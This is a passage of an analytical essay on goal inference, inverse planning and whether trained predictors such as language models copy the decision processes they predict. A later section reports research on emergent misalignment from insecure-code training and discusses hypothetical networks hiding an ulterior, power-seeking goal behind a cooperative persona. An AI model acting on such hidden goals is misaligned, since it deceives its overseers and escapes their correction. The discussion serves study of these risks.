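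Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals in this way. Sixteen participants watched a dot, described as a member of an intelligent alien species, move through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals. At pauses along the way, they rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a wall had a gap that gave a short cut to one goal. If the dot went round the wall instead of through the gap, participants rated that goal less likely. The same path did not lower the rating when the wall was solid. A version of the model in which goals could change along the way had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings. A simple rule based only on the latest move reached 0.96, since the two gave similar answers in most scenes. In a second experiment, participants judged what the goal had been earlier in the path, and the correlations were 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the rule.

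In a third experiment, 23 participants saw up to four of a dot's journeys and then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. If the dot had made a detour through the same place on every earlier journey, participants expected it to go there again. Their judgements correlated at 0.96 with the predictions of a model that allowed for a stop on the way, and at −0.03 with those of a model that always predicted the direct route.

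These close fits are good evidence that people expect an agent in a maze to behave efficiently. But the targets were dots whose paths the researchers had drawn, so the fits are not evidence that people behave efficiently.

### When the target acts from habit

Suppose that the woman in the hall steps left from habit, whether she wants the café or the library. After seeing the step, the predictor should still think it 50% likely that she wants the café. But if he assumes that she is planning with *b* at 1, he will be 98% sure that she does. If she wants the same thing the next day and steps left again, he will be 99.97% sure.

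As long as nothing changes, he will keep predicting her first step correctly. But if she wants the library, he is wrong about where she will end up. When the café and the library swap places, he will be almost certain that she will step right, and she will step left. A lower *b* would make him less confident, but it would not describe her any better, because it treats departures from the efficient route as random, and hers always go the same way.

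He could allow for habit by assuming a one in ten chance that she always steps left. A single left step then makes the café 89% likely. After ten left steps the figure is still 89%, because a woman who wants the café and a woman who always steps left do the same thing every day. To tell them apart, he needs to see what she does when the efficient step is to the right.

Baker and colleagues distinguish planning with a model of the world from simpler learning that doesn't use one, and cite evidence that the brain does both. Their method infers goals by inverting only planning. They say that if someone regularly goes a few blocks out of her way at the same spot and time of day, she probably has a reason, such as shopping for groceries. This is usually sensible, but if the shop closed last year and she still walks past it from habit, her regularity will make the predictor more confident that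 she is going there to shop.

### Whose planner the predictor inverts

To work out what an efficient agent would do, the predictor needs a way to generate plans. It could use a theory of planning, as Baker and colleagues first had in mind, or its own ability to plan. Gordon favours the second because it is more economical, and he also appeals to the comparison with vision that inspired inverse planning. On that account, the brain interprets a scene by searching for a way to build it. By analogy, it should interpret an action by searching for a way to plan it, without using a theory of planning.

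He also cites evidence that watching someone move interferes with one's own movements, more so if the other person is moving towards a visible goal. He takes this as a sign that the same system plans one's own actions and interprets other people's. The evidence does suggest that acting and watching compete for some of the same resources, but it doesn't show that the shared part of the brain works out the goal.

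If people do reuse their own planner, they have to decide what to do with their own beliefs and desires while they use it. In *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, Gordon considers somebody who sees a puddle in another person's path. Gordon concludes that the observer keeps his own beliefs and desires by default and changes them when a forecast fails or he has some other reason to. Clearing them all away would lose the useful facts that there is a puddle and that nobody likes wet feet, while keeping them all would leave no room for differences between him and the other person. He might also have a general rule that people avoid puddles, but Gordon suspects that people get such rules by projecting their own desires. The observer has no rule for predicting whether a sprinter will run round a puddle on the track or straight through it, so he has to weigh the desire to stay dry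 against the desire to win.

Rebecca Saxe, one of the developers of inverse planning, told Gordon she agrees that people mostly explain actions by facts and mention beliefs only in exceptional cases. Gordon replies that this follows if people reuse their own planner, whereas a defender of the theory-based account has to add it. This is a weak reason to prefer his account, since a theory could include a rule that other people know whatever the predictor knows.

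Gordon's version again requires the predictor to resemble the target. Suppose the predictor has a bad knee, so reaching the library after a step left would take him 6 units of effort. The woman is agile and would need only 2.5. If he uses his own effort values, a left step makes him 98% sure that she wants the café. With hers, and *b* still at 1, he should be only 62% sure. He can correct this if he knows how agile she is. A difference in how the two of them plan is harder to correct. If she never looks far enough ahead to notice the barrier, he can get the right forecast by pretending that she believes there isn't one, but this hides a process error by changing an input.

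Baker and colleagues suggest a way to decide between the two accounts. Researchers could measure how observers plan their own actions, run those plans in reverse, and check whether the results predict how the same observers interpret other people's actions. The test would be most informative with observers who plan badly. If they reuse their own planner, they should misread efficient people in ways that match their own planning mistakes.

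### Why behaviour alone doesn't reveal goals

Whichever planner the predictor uses, he assumes that it matches the target's. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that he can't avoid this assumption by watching her, however long he watches. AI researchers hope to avoid the same assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program works out what people want from what they do, but the proof applies there too.

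An agent can be described by a reward function and a planner. The reward function *R* scores every action in every situation by how much the agent wants it. The planner *p* turns any reward function into a policy π, which lists what the agent does in each situation. An observer sees the policy and looks for a planner and a reward function such that *p*(*R*) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. The proof of this theorem uses a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. An observer who sees only that somebody always steps left therefore can't rule out any reward function.

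An observer who rejects such a planner as absurd and prefers the simplest explanation may still end up with an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Adding one short step to that program computes the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Some absurd explanations are hardly longer than that, such as that the agent wants nothing and simply behaves as it does, or that it wants, at every moment, to do exactly what it is doing.

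A sensible explanation of a person has to include her biases, which need a long description. For example, people will pay more for goods after thinking about an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are probably longer than absurd ones. Their result also depends on measuring length in a reasonable programming language. Penalising explanations that take a long time to compute doesn't solve the problem either.

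They also show that every explanation has a reversed version of about the same length. If an agent wants *R* and plans well, we can equally say that it wants the opposite of *R* and always chooses what it wants least. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent will do in every situation. Their theorem is therefore about finding goals and does not by itself limit prediction. A real predictor has seen the target in only some situations, and explanations that imply the same behavior in those may imply different behavior in others. The table gives three explanations of why the woman steps left.

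| Explanation | Her step in the familiar layout | Her step after the swap | Where a friend who knew what she wanted would take her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the café and plans well | Left | Right | To the café |
| She wants the library but always steps left | Left | Left | To the library |
| She wants to avoid the café but always chooses what she wants least | Left | Right | Anywhere but the café |

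In the familiar layout, the predictor can rely on her record, so it doesn't matter which explanation he accepts, or whether he has one. After the swap he has no record for the new layout, so his forecast depends on how much of her past behaviour he attributes to what she wants and how much to how she plans. If he has mistaken a habit for a goal, he will expect her to change direction when she won't.

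The reversed explanation is harmless as long as he keeps its goal and its way of planning together, because the pair gives the same forecasts as the first explanation in every layout. It does harm when he combines its goal with a different way of planning, as he would if he tried to predict how she would act after good advice, or if he built a machine to get her what she wants.

People nevertheless constantly attribute goals to one another, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable, and that they cannot have learned these from observation alone. The equivalence assumption could be one of them. If the predictor assumes that the target plans roughly as he does, he has settled on a planner and can work out the goal. Resemblance would then matter even to a predictor who thinks only about goals,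 because it would give him a reason to choose one explanation over others.

Another way to choose is to look at how the target reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only an unlikely hand could beat. Bob is betting very confidently, but she stays in the game. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the unlikely hand. An observer who could follow the steps of her reasoning could tell which goal she had, provided that he knew what each step was about.

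### Learning how the target plans

A predictor could try to learn the target's planner instead of assuming one that may be wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) shows why this would be useful with the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. An observer who treats her errors as random can't tell that she underestimated the work. An observer who assumes she overvalues immediate pleasure may decide she enjoys writing all night.

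The researchers used simulated agents so that they would know the agents' true goals. Each agent moved around small mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned well. Others gave too much weight to near-term rewards, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the chance of slipping. Each type also had a version that chose its moves with some randomness.

A neural network then learned to predict the agent's moves from a maze and its rewards. To infer unknown rewards, the researchers adjusted their estimate of them until the trained network produced the observed moves. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they had to build in some assumption. In one method, they gave the network the true rewards in 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. In another, they gave it no true rewards but first trained it to imitate a good planner, then adjusted its planning and the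 estimated rewards together.

To score the inferred rewards, the researchers planned perfectly for them and measured how much of the available true reward the resulting plans earned. Learning the planner helped when results were averaged over all the agents. The method with known rewards earned 89.5% and the method that started from a good planner earned 86.4%, while networks that assumed a fixed planner earned 79.7% if they assumed random errors and 67.0% if they assumed none. But a neural network only approximates a planner, and this lost more reward than learning the planner gained. When the target planned well, an exact calculation of good planning recovered rewards that earned 98.1%, while no network reached 90%. However, the exact calculation's score fell to 8.7% when the target planned in the same way but chose with some randomness.

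Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted an agent's moves in new mazes with the same rewards but different walls. These are the results for the agent that planned well.

| Model of the agent's planning | True reward earned from the inferred rewards | Moves predicted in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation of good planning | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network trained only to imitate good planning | 87.3% | 61.3% |
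| Network that learned from known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network that began as a good planner, then learned planning and rewards together | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network that learned planning and rewards together from nothing | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The network in the last row predicted the most moves, although the rewards it had inferred were almost worthless. As in a reversed explanation, the rewards and the planning worked only as a pair, and the rewards were useless when the researchers combined them with a different planner. Accurate prediction, even in new situations, is therefore poor evidence that a predictor has identified the target's goals. A change that separates the rewards from the planning is a harder test than moving the walls.

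These methods also depend on the target planning the same way in every maze. The researchers call this a strong assumption because people probably use different shortcuts for different kinds of task. They did not test their methods on people.

Later work shows that a target's biases can help a predictor who knows about them. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent near a hole, with two rewards it might go for. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about which one it prefers. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows it is optimistic can tell which one it wants. The observer needs an accurate account of how the agent plans, and the assumption that it plans efficiently is only one possible account.

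### Predicting the outcome and predicting the moves

Goal-based inference is usually better at predicting the outcome of a target's actions than the actions themselves. Csibra and Gergely distinguish these two tasks. Someone who sees a friend making coffee can predict that there will soon be coffee. Predicting each step she will take is harder, because the steps also depend on the kitchen and on her habits, abilities and preferences.

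Several ways of reaching a goal are often equally efficient, so assuming efficiency doesn't always tell a predictor which one the target will choose. Suppose a woman is walking to a station three blocks north and three blocks east in a city with a square grid of streets. She has 20 equally short routes to choose from. A predictor who knows her goal can be confident that she will reach the station, but if she has no favourite route, he has one chance in 20 of naming the one she takes. If she does have a favourite, he can learn it by watching her, or he may guess it because he would choose the same one. Similarly, in the mazes that Shah and colleagues used, several moves were often equally good, which made high accuracy difficult for every method.

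The difference is greatest when the target is much more capable than the predictor. A weak chess player can be sure that Stockfish will beat him just by knowing that it plays to win and is far better than he is. But he can't predict its moves. Otherwise he could play as well as it does by choosing the same moves.

A forecast of efficient action goes wrong when the target is less capable. Stockfish plays more efficiently than any person, yet it mispredicted most of the human moves in McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's tests. People make mistakes, and the efficiency principle doesn't predict which ones. When the woman in the hall steps left from habit on her way to the library, the predictor gets her destination wrong even though it gets her move right.

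A predictor's model of planning therefore has to match the target's more closely when he is predicting her exact moves than when he is predicting the outcome. To predict the outcome, he needs the target to be good enough at getting what she wants, but he can ignore most of how she does it. Predicting her exact moves also requires knowing her habits, her errors and how she chooses between equally good options. Neural networks that learn from recorded games face this harder task, because correctly forecasting the winner does not lower their loss on the next move.

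## Must a trained predictor copy the process it predicts? The theoretical arguments

A network that predicts nearly all of the moves in people's recorded games does not necessarily work as people do. Mathematicians who study prediction have an example that shows why, with a target so simple that one can work out every correct forecast.

### A source with two hidden states

A hypothetical source prints 1s and 0s. It is always in one of two states, A or B, which an observer can't see. From A it always prints a 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal chance. From B it either prints a 1 and stays in B, or prints a 0 and returns to A, again with equal chance. Its output consists of runs of 1s separated by single 0s. Travers and Crutchfield (2011), in *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines*, analyse a general version of this source, called the simple nonunifilar source. "Nonunifilar"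 means that the printed symbol doesn't always determine the next state. When the source prints a 1 from A, it may end up in either state.

An observer who has just seen a 0 knows that the source is in A and that the next symbol will be a 1. After that 1, the source is equally likely to be in A or B. Four outcomes are now equally likely: the source prints a 1 from A and stays there, prints a 1 from A and moves to B, prints a 1 from B and stays there, or prints a 0 from B. The chance of a 0 is therefore 1/4. If a second 1 appears instead, three possibilities remain, and in two of them the source is now in B. Since B prints a 0 half the time, the chance of a 0 is now 1/3. The same reasoning gives the general rule in the last row of the table.

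| 1s since the last 0 | Chance that the source is in B | Chance that it prints a 0 next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| *n* | *n*/(*n* + 1) | *n*/(2(*n* + 1)) |

The chance of a 0 keeps rising towards 1/2 but never reaches it, so each run length has a different correct forecast. A predictor that is always exactly right must therefore distinguish infinitely many histories, even though the source has only two states.

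One way to do this is to keep a running belief about the source. If *b* is the chance that the source is in B, the chance of a 0 is *b*/2. After each 1, *b* changes to 1/(2 − *b*), and after each 0 it returns to zero. Another way is to count the 1s since the last 0. If the count is *n*, the chance of a 0 is *n*/(2(*n* + 1)). The two methods always give the same forecasts, but only the first represents the source. It has a number that stands for the source's state and a rule based on how the source moves between A and B, while nothing in the counting method corresponds to either state.

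The difference would matter if somebody opened the source and reported that it was in B. A predictor with a running belief could set *b* to 1 and correctly predict a 0 with probability 1/2 until a 0 appeared. A predictor that only counted couldn't use the report, because no count makes the formula equal 1/2.

A third predictor could store the forecasts for runs of up to nine 1s and use 0.475 for anything longer. Only about 1% of runs reach ten, and the forecast for those is off by at most 0.025. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) similarly fits models with one to five states, because no exact predictive model of this source can have a finite number of states. A neural network also has finite memory, and a short table would give it almost as low a loss as the exact method.

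A predictor might instead have a copy of the source. He could start it in A after each 0, but it would make its own random choices and soon print something different. If he started 1,024 copies and discarded each one when its output failed to match the source's, about 11 would be left after ten 1s, ten in B and one in A. About five of those would print a 0 next, which gives the correct probability of a 0, 5/11. So even a perfect copy of the target's process isn't enough when the target's state is hidden. The predictor must also infer that state, which here requires running about a thousand copies.

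### Predicting can take more memory than producing

Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, imagine a mouse running from a fox and ask whether some escape paths are easier to produce than to predict. They study a different family of sources, which produce 0s and 1s, with the chance of each symbol depending only on the symbol before. Suppose each symbol differs from the previous one 45% of the time. To give the right odds for the next symbol, a predictor must remember the last one, which takes one full bit of memory because 0s and 1s are equally common.

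The source can work with less memory than the predictor. Before each symbol, a hidden random choice determines whether the source tosses a fair coin (90% of the time) or repeats the last symbol. When it is going to toss the coin, it doesn't need to store the last symbol. Its average memory, measured by the entropy of its states, is about 0.57 bits. Ruebeck and colleagues found a source that produces the same sequences with even less. The predictor can't discard the last symbol in the same way because the source's choice is hidden.

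They also point out that the smallest predictive model needs at least as much memory as the smallest generative one, because anything that can predict a sequence can also produce it. Predicting a source exactly can therefore take more memory than generating its output, and for some sources it takes far more. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) describes a small source called mess3 for which an exact predictor needs uncountably many states. In such cases, past symbols never fully determine the source's hidden state, so an exact predictor must track probabilities over the hidden states. Researchers have found this kind of belief-tracking inside transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

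### Why training might favour the target's own steps

People are much more varied than these sources, which is a reason to expect a network to learn their steps. Suppose a girl adds numbers column by column but never carries, so she gets 75 for 47 + 38. A predictor could memorise her answer to each of the 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, or it could learn her procedure, which takes one sentence to state and works for numbers of any length. A network would see only some of the pairs in training, and of the two methods, only the procedure would predict her answers to the rest, including the ones she gets wrong.

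A person can face an unlimited number of situations, but a brain of limited size produces all their choices. A network can't store every choice, so it does better if it learns something that generates them. The person's systematic errors strengthen this argument, because the same steps produce both right and wrong answers.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, make a similar argument about language models. They say that a network needs to understand the algorithm for long multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, and the rules of chess to continue many different games. They extend this argument to people. In one of their examples, a network that had only learned to predict text continued a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the continuation, David gave her a lukewarm reference because he had secretly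 wanted the job for months. Marks and colleagues argue that writing this required a model of what both characters believed and wanted. The example is weak evidence by itself, since rivalry over a job is a familiar plot and a network could have learned it without learning how people weigh loyalty against ambition.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, list nine things that a language model might be doing internally, one of which is applying a loose collection of rules of thumb. They reject this for networks that perform general tasks at a human level or better, because predicting agents like humans should require some optimisation, which means searching for the option that best serves a goal. But even if prediction requires such a search, a network could search in a very different way from people, as a chess engine does.

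Shortcuts also tend to fail on new problems. Someone who can add properly could predict the girl's answers by finding the correct sum and subtracting ten whenever the units digits add up to ten or more. This works for every pair of two-digit numbers. But for 258 + 367, she will write 515 because she fails to carry both times, while the shortcut gives 615. A predictor that had learned her steps would get this right even if it had never seen her add three-digit numbers. If the training examples include longer sums, the shortcut will raise the network's loss, and training will tend to replace it.

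### Other steps that give the same answers

Training need not replace the shortcut with the girl's own steps. The predictor could work out the correct sum, which she never does, then subtract ten if the units digits add up to ten or more, a further hundred if the tens digits do, and so on for every column except the last. This rule matches her answers for numbers of any length and is nearly as short as hers. Compactness is therefore a reason to reject the memorised table, but not to prefer her procedure to this rule.

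The most compact solution also depends on what the network has already learned. Most sums in its training text are probably correct, so learning proper addition would improve its predictions anyway. It may then need fewer weights to turn a right answer into the expected wrong one than to learn a second way of adding. Maia-2, which holds much of the information needed to avoid the blunders it predicts, may do something similar in chess.

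Networks and people also have different limits. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each word, so it can take only so many steps in sequence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, notes in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that much of the text on the internet took people hours or days to write. GPT-4 has to predict each word in perhaps 200 steps. If the writer left no record of the intermediate steps, the network can't go through them all and has to find a method that takes fewer. It can compensate by doing many calculations at once and drawing on far more stored text than anyone could remember.

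The network has more opportunity to copy the writer when the text includes the working. If the girl writes out each column as she goes, the network can predict one small step at a time and use each step to predict the next. Language models that reason in writing before they answer gain extra steps in the same way. But Hubinger and colleagues warn that the way people divide up a problem may not suit a network. People choose steps that they find easy, and other steps may be easier for the network.

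Training can also lead the network to organise its calculations differently from the process it predicts. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains that in a transformer, the calculations for one word feed into the predictions for later words, so training adjusts them to help with the whole passage. This rewards thinking ahead, for instance when the network predicts a chess move, and in this respect the network might come to resemble a player. But the network thinks ahead to predict the text rather than to play the game. Hubinger and colleagues note that the loss also rewards predicting details such as synonyms and formatting, which have little to do with whether the writer's plan will work.

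The girl only has to add, whereas a network that predicts many children must also infer which kind of child it is predicting. Suppose that 30% of the children in a school never carry. The rest carry correctly but have a 1% chance of giving an answer that is ten too low on a sum like 47 + 38. Before the network has seen any of a child's work, it should give 75 a probability of about 31% as the answer to that sum. If the child then writes 75, the probability that this child never carries rises to about 98%. An answer of 55 to 21 + 34 would not have changed that probability, because both kinds of children get that sum right. None of the children does this calculation, so a network that had learned both ways of adding would still need a way to choose between them. Yudkowsky thinks identifying the writer can be noticeably harder than the final step of producing the word.

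### Yudkowsky's case against the human-like predictor

Yudkowsky's main argument is that predicting a person is harder than being one. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. To write the line "8633, 89, 97", the writer only has to multiply 89 by 97. A network that reads from left to right sees 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. To use the writer's procedure, the network would have to multiply one pair of primes after another until it found the right pair, which would take far too long for large primes. Yudkowsky accepts that GPT models won't succeed with large primes, but argues that their loss would keep falling if they did.

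Yudkowsky makes the same point about nonsense. If someone asks you to make up words, you can say "ringa mongo" without effort, and whatever you say counts as human speech. A mind that heard "ringa" and gave "mongo" a 20% chance would have to know a great deal about you. He also imagines an actress who knows a man so well that she can predict his mistakes and reproduce them on stage, without becoming as prone to error as he is. Similarly, a person can predict how a flint handaxe will chip without behaving like flint. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if the networks ended up thinking as humans do, because their task is different from being human, and harder.

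The examples establish that a predictor can be more capable than its target and can reproduce errors without being prone to them. They give weaker support to the conclusion about how networks think. One reader commented under Yudkowsky's post that its arguments support only the claim that the training task is prediction, while its title is a claim about what trained networks are. Another objected that comparing the difficulty of two tasks makes little sense without saying how well one must do them. It is easier to predict what will reach your eyes well enough to live an ordinary life than to predict nearly every word on the internet, but no one can predict what will reach their eyes perfectly.

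Other readers replied that networks have limited resources and won't learn everything that would reduce the loss. Learning to predict made-up words or random slips reduces it very little. Systematic errors are worth predicting, and the simplest way to predict them may be to go through the steps that cause them. On this view, a predictor of moderate ability may be more like its human targets than an ideal one would be, because an ideal predictor would have the resources to use other methods. This argument seems right but incomplete, because the girl's sums show that a method needing little computation can still start from the correct answer.

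Some of the readers' test cases depend on what a network has already learned. Suppose a network predicts the outcome of a news story better when it first predicts a person reasoning about the story step by step. This would suggest that it has learned some useful human steps. If it does better by predicting the outcome directly, it must be using some other process. The result could differ between kinds of question, and neither result would follow from the loss alone. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a related point by comparing networks with brains. An AI can be described as predicting the next word, and a person can equally be described as predicting what he will sense next, but neither description explains how they solve problems.

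Yudkowsky gives a different argument in *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, last updated in 2025). He writes that "Words only trace our real thoughts", and that much of human thought never appears in any training data, so a network can't learn those parts by direct imitation. A powerful enough network might contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans", but he says that this would no longer really be imitating human thought. He also thinks that GPT-3's internal concepts are probably so alien that nobody could translate them into human ones.

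Steps that are missing from the data can sometimes still be recovered. The girl's answers don't describe how she adds, but a teacher can work it out from a few dozen of them. Whether a network can do this for harder decisions depends on how many other processes would fit the same text and how easily training finds them.

### What a simulator simulates

Yudkowsky ends his post by saying that GPTs are not simulators. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous author janus, had already made the word popular. According to one reply to Yudkowsky, people use "GPT" to mean two things, and "simulator" is the right word for one of them. The reply quotes janus's account of how a predictor can generate text. A program draws a word from the network's predictions, adds it to the passage, and runs the network again. After many repetitions, the passage may contain a whole conversation between fictional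 people.

janus distinguishes the network from the characters in the text and compares it to the laws of physics. When a student fails an exam, nobody says that the laws of physics got the questions wrong, although everything the student did obeyed them. In the same way, a network can generate a foolish character without being foolish, and a character who wants something without wanting it.

This use of "simulator" is broader than the philosophers' "simulation", which means running one's own decision process. Suppose a program uses the counting method, keeping track of the number *n* of 1s since the last 0 and printing a 0 with probability *n*/(2(*n* + 1)). Its output follows exactly the same probabilities as the two-state source's, so no statistical test of the output could tell them apart. The program simulates the source in janus's sense, but has no state A or B. A network could likewise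 generate realistic people without following the steps people use to decide. Yudkowsky and janus can therefore both be right, since Yudkowsky is mostly concerned with how the network makes its predictions and janus with what those predictions can produce.

Hubinger and colleagues consider it implausible that a capable language model represents only one writer at a time, because what people write depends on the world around them. Suppose a newspaper report is about to name the winner of an election. A model of how the journalist writes helps to predict the phrasing, but the name depends on how people voted. Hubinger and colleagues compare a body of training text to the view from a camera. They think the network must model events in the world, how those events affect what people write, and how someone later collected the writing from the internet. They expect it to model the writer's immediate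 surroundings in more detail than distant events. A human decision process would then be only one part of what the network represents.

They are unsure how a network uses its model of the world to make a prediction, and expect that researchers will have to look inside networks to find out.

### Representing a decision process and deciding by one

The girl's teacher can predict her answers by adding without carrying, as she does, but he carries when he adds up his own shopping. He represents her decision process without using it to make his own decisions. The girl does use it, though she may not be able to describe it. People arguing about whether language models are "human-like" often confuse representing a process with using it. Like the teacher, a network might represent a human decision process very accurately but make its own choices by a different process.

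A network only outputs probabilities, and a separate program draws the words, but the network still makes choices of its own in how it uses its limited computing power. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of predicting what will appear on a web forum tomorrow. No predictor can model the whole world, so a good one must concentrate on the parts that matter. They conclude that a competent predictor will be to some extent a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for good options. Such a predictor might represent perfectly how a person allocates attention and still allocate its own computation differently, because its limits are different.

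The issue is more pressing when developers turn a network into an assistant that can send messages or run programs. They first train the network to predict text, which produces a base model. *On the functional self of LLMs* (2025) describes a base model as something like a predictor or simulator of every person in its training data, with no reason to identify with any of them. Further training makes it respond consistently as one character. In what Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model, the network first learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant's traits then largely explain the system's behavior.

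Their best evidence comes from experiments in which a small change in training has wide effects. When researchers trained models to write insecure computer code in answer to ordinary requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely than others to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. When the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the models learned to write essentially the same code but did not become malicious in general. This comparison is persuasive because the main difference was what the code implied about its writer. It is good evidence that a representation of a character affects what the system does, though other things may affect it too.

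Marks and colleagues describe two opposite views of what else there might be in the network besides the Assistant. In the first, the network is a "masked shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction that plays the Assistant for reasons of its own. In the second, the network is like an operating system running a simulation in which the Assistant lives, and it has no aims and only works out what the Assistant would probably do. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* (2026) says that on this second view all of the model's decision-making goes through the persona, and suggests that current models are probably somewhere between the two. Anthropic, where Marks and colleagues work, says in *Persona selection model* that it is confident the account captures an important part of how assistants behave but less confident that it is complete.

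Both views allow the network to represent human decisions accurately. They differ over whether the process it represents also makes the system's choices. Suppose the Assistant has a reason to tell a user about a mistake. On the operating-system view, it will tell the user if a person with the Assistant's character would. On the shoggoth view, the network may represent that honest response just as well but choose another that serves a different goal.

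Hubinger and colleagues consider a network of this second kind, which predicts well during training only because doing so helps it gain power later. They think training on prediction is less likely to produce such a network than training on most other goals. Any accurate predictor needs a detailed model of the world, and once it has one, the aim of predicting the next word is very simple to specify. An ulterior goal would therefore be little or no simpler. By contrast, an aim such as satisfying human preferences is hard to specify even with a perfect model of the world, so a simpler ulterior goal might have an advantage. However, they add that the network must also learn how the world produces its training text, and that there are many ways to extend that relationship to unfamiliar situations.

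This argument concerns which goals training is likely to produce, and it applies most directly to base models. It doesn't imply that an honest predictor would make decisions the way people do. The operating system in Marks and colleagues' comparison, for example, has no hidden goal but isn't a person. Years of human-like replies wouldn't rule out the shoggoth either, because a network with a hidden goal would give the same replies for as long as staying in character served that goal.

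## Experiments in which people predict others like and unlike themselves

People resemble themselves more closely than they resemble anyone else, so if they predict by simulation, they should predict their own actions best. Knoblich and Flach (2001), in *Predicting the Effects of Actions*, tested this with darts. They filmed 104 casual players from the side as they threw at a board divided into upper, middle and lower thirds. At least a week later, each player watched 120 clips of their own throws and 120 of somebody else's. Each clip stopped just before the dart left the hand, and the player had to say which third of the board it had hit. The players worked in pairs, and both members of a pair watched the same two tapes, one showing each member's throws, so the results can't be due to some people's throws being easier to read.

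Knoblich and Flach measured accuracy by d′, a score that is zero for guesswork and rises as people get better at telling neighbouring thirds apart. In the first half of the clips, the players scored 0.59 on their own throws and 0.57 on the other person's. In the second half, they scored 0.74 and 0.60. This advantage is small, since a player with no bias towards either answer would choose correctly between two neighbouring thirds about 64% of the time at a score of 0.74 and 62% at 0.60. Over all the clips, the advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.09, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 9% of the time), but its growth from the first half to the second was. Knoblich and Flach think that the players needed time to connect an unfamiliar side view of themselves with the experience of throwing.

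The players knew whom they were watching, which may have affected their answers. But Knoblich and Flach mention another study in which people predicted pen strokes better from their own writing even when nobody told them whose it was. People may also predict their own movements better because they know what those movements look like. In the study *Throwing in the dark*, one group practised throwing darts without seeing their own movements, and learned only where each dart landed. They became better at predicting throws from video clips, and did as well as people who could see while they practised. People who only watched throws did not improve. This is good evidence that making a movement helps people predict it, even if they have not seen themselves make it.

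People may judge the intentions of someone they know well as accurately as their own. In *Predicting Intentions of a Familiar Significant Other Beyond the Mirror Neuron System*, 24 people judged the intentions behind actions by themselves, their partner and a stranger. They were right 89.8% of the time about themselves, 91.2% about their partner and 88.6% about the stranger. The difference between self and partner was not significant, and accuracy for those two combined was only slightly higher than for the stranger.

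*Knowing me, knowing you* (Barnby, Raihani and Dayan, 2022) reports that similarity to another person makes people more accurate at predicting that person and less inclined to attribute harmful intent to them. We would expect this if people predict by simulation, but people who used a theory would probably also do better with others like themselves, since they too would often have to assume that others shared their beliefs. The advantage is therefore evidence that predictors rely on likeness, but not that they run their own decision process.

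### Reading movements unlike one's own

Psychologists have usually studied how well autistic people understand non-autistic people, and have attributed autistic people's difficulties to a deficit in theory of mind. In *Interaction Takes Two*, Edey, Cook and colleagues (2016) also tested how well non-autistic people understand autistic people. They asked autistic and non-autistic adults to act out coaxing, mocking, seducing or surprising by using magnets to move two triangles around a table. The autistic adults' triangles moved with more jerk, meaning their acceleration changed more abruptly.

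Later, 24 non-autistic and 22 autistic adults watched 48 of the animations and rated from 1 to 50 how strongly each one showed each of the four actions. Their accuracy was the rating for the intended action minus the average rating for the other three. Non-autistic observers were more accurate with animations by non-autistic people than with those by autistic people, by 0.66 standard deviations. Autistic observers were about equally accurate with both kinds, with a gap of 0.14 standard deviations.

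Unlike the non-autistic observers, the autistic observers did not find the autistic adults' animations harder to interpret, as they should have if those animations were simply less clear. However, the statistical evidence that the two groups of observers differed in this respect is thin (p = 0.048). Before moving the triangles, each animator had also described what they planned to show. Edey and colleagues found that non-autistic volunteers understood the two groups' descriptions equally well, so the non-autistic observers' difficulty seems to come from the movements rather than the ideas behind them.

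The autistic observers, however, did not do better with animations by autistic people, although they should have if likeness were all that mattered. Edey and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Autistic people's movements may vary more, so that one autistic person is not an especially good model of another. Or autistic people may have learned to read non-autistic movements because they see them all their lives. Practice, rather than resemblance, may also explain the non-autistic observers' advantage, since they too have mostly watched non-autistic people. Edey and colleagues propose testing non-autistic people who have spent a lot of time with autistic people. If those observers lost the advantage while still moving as they always had, practice would be the better explanation.

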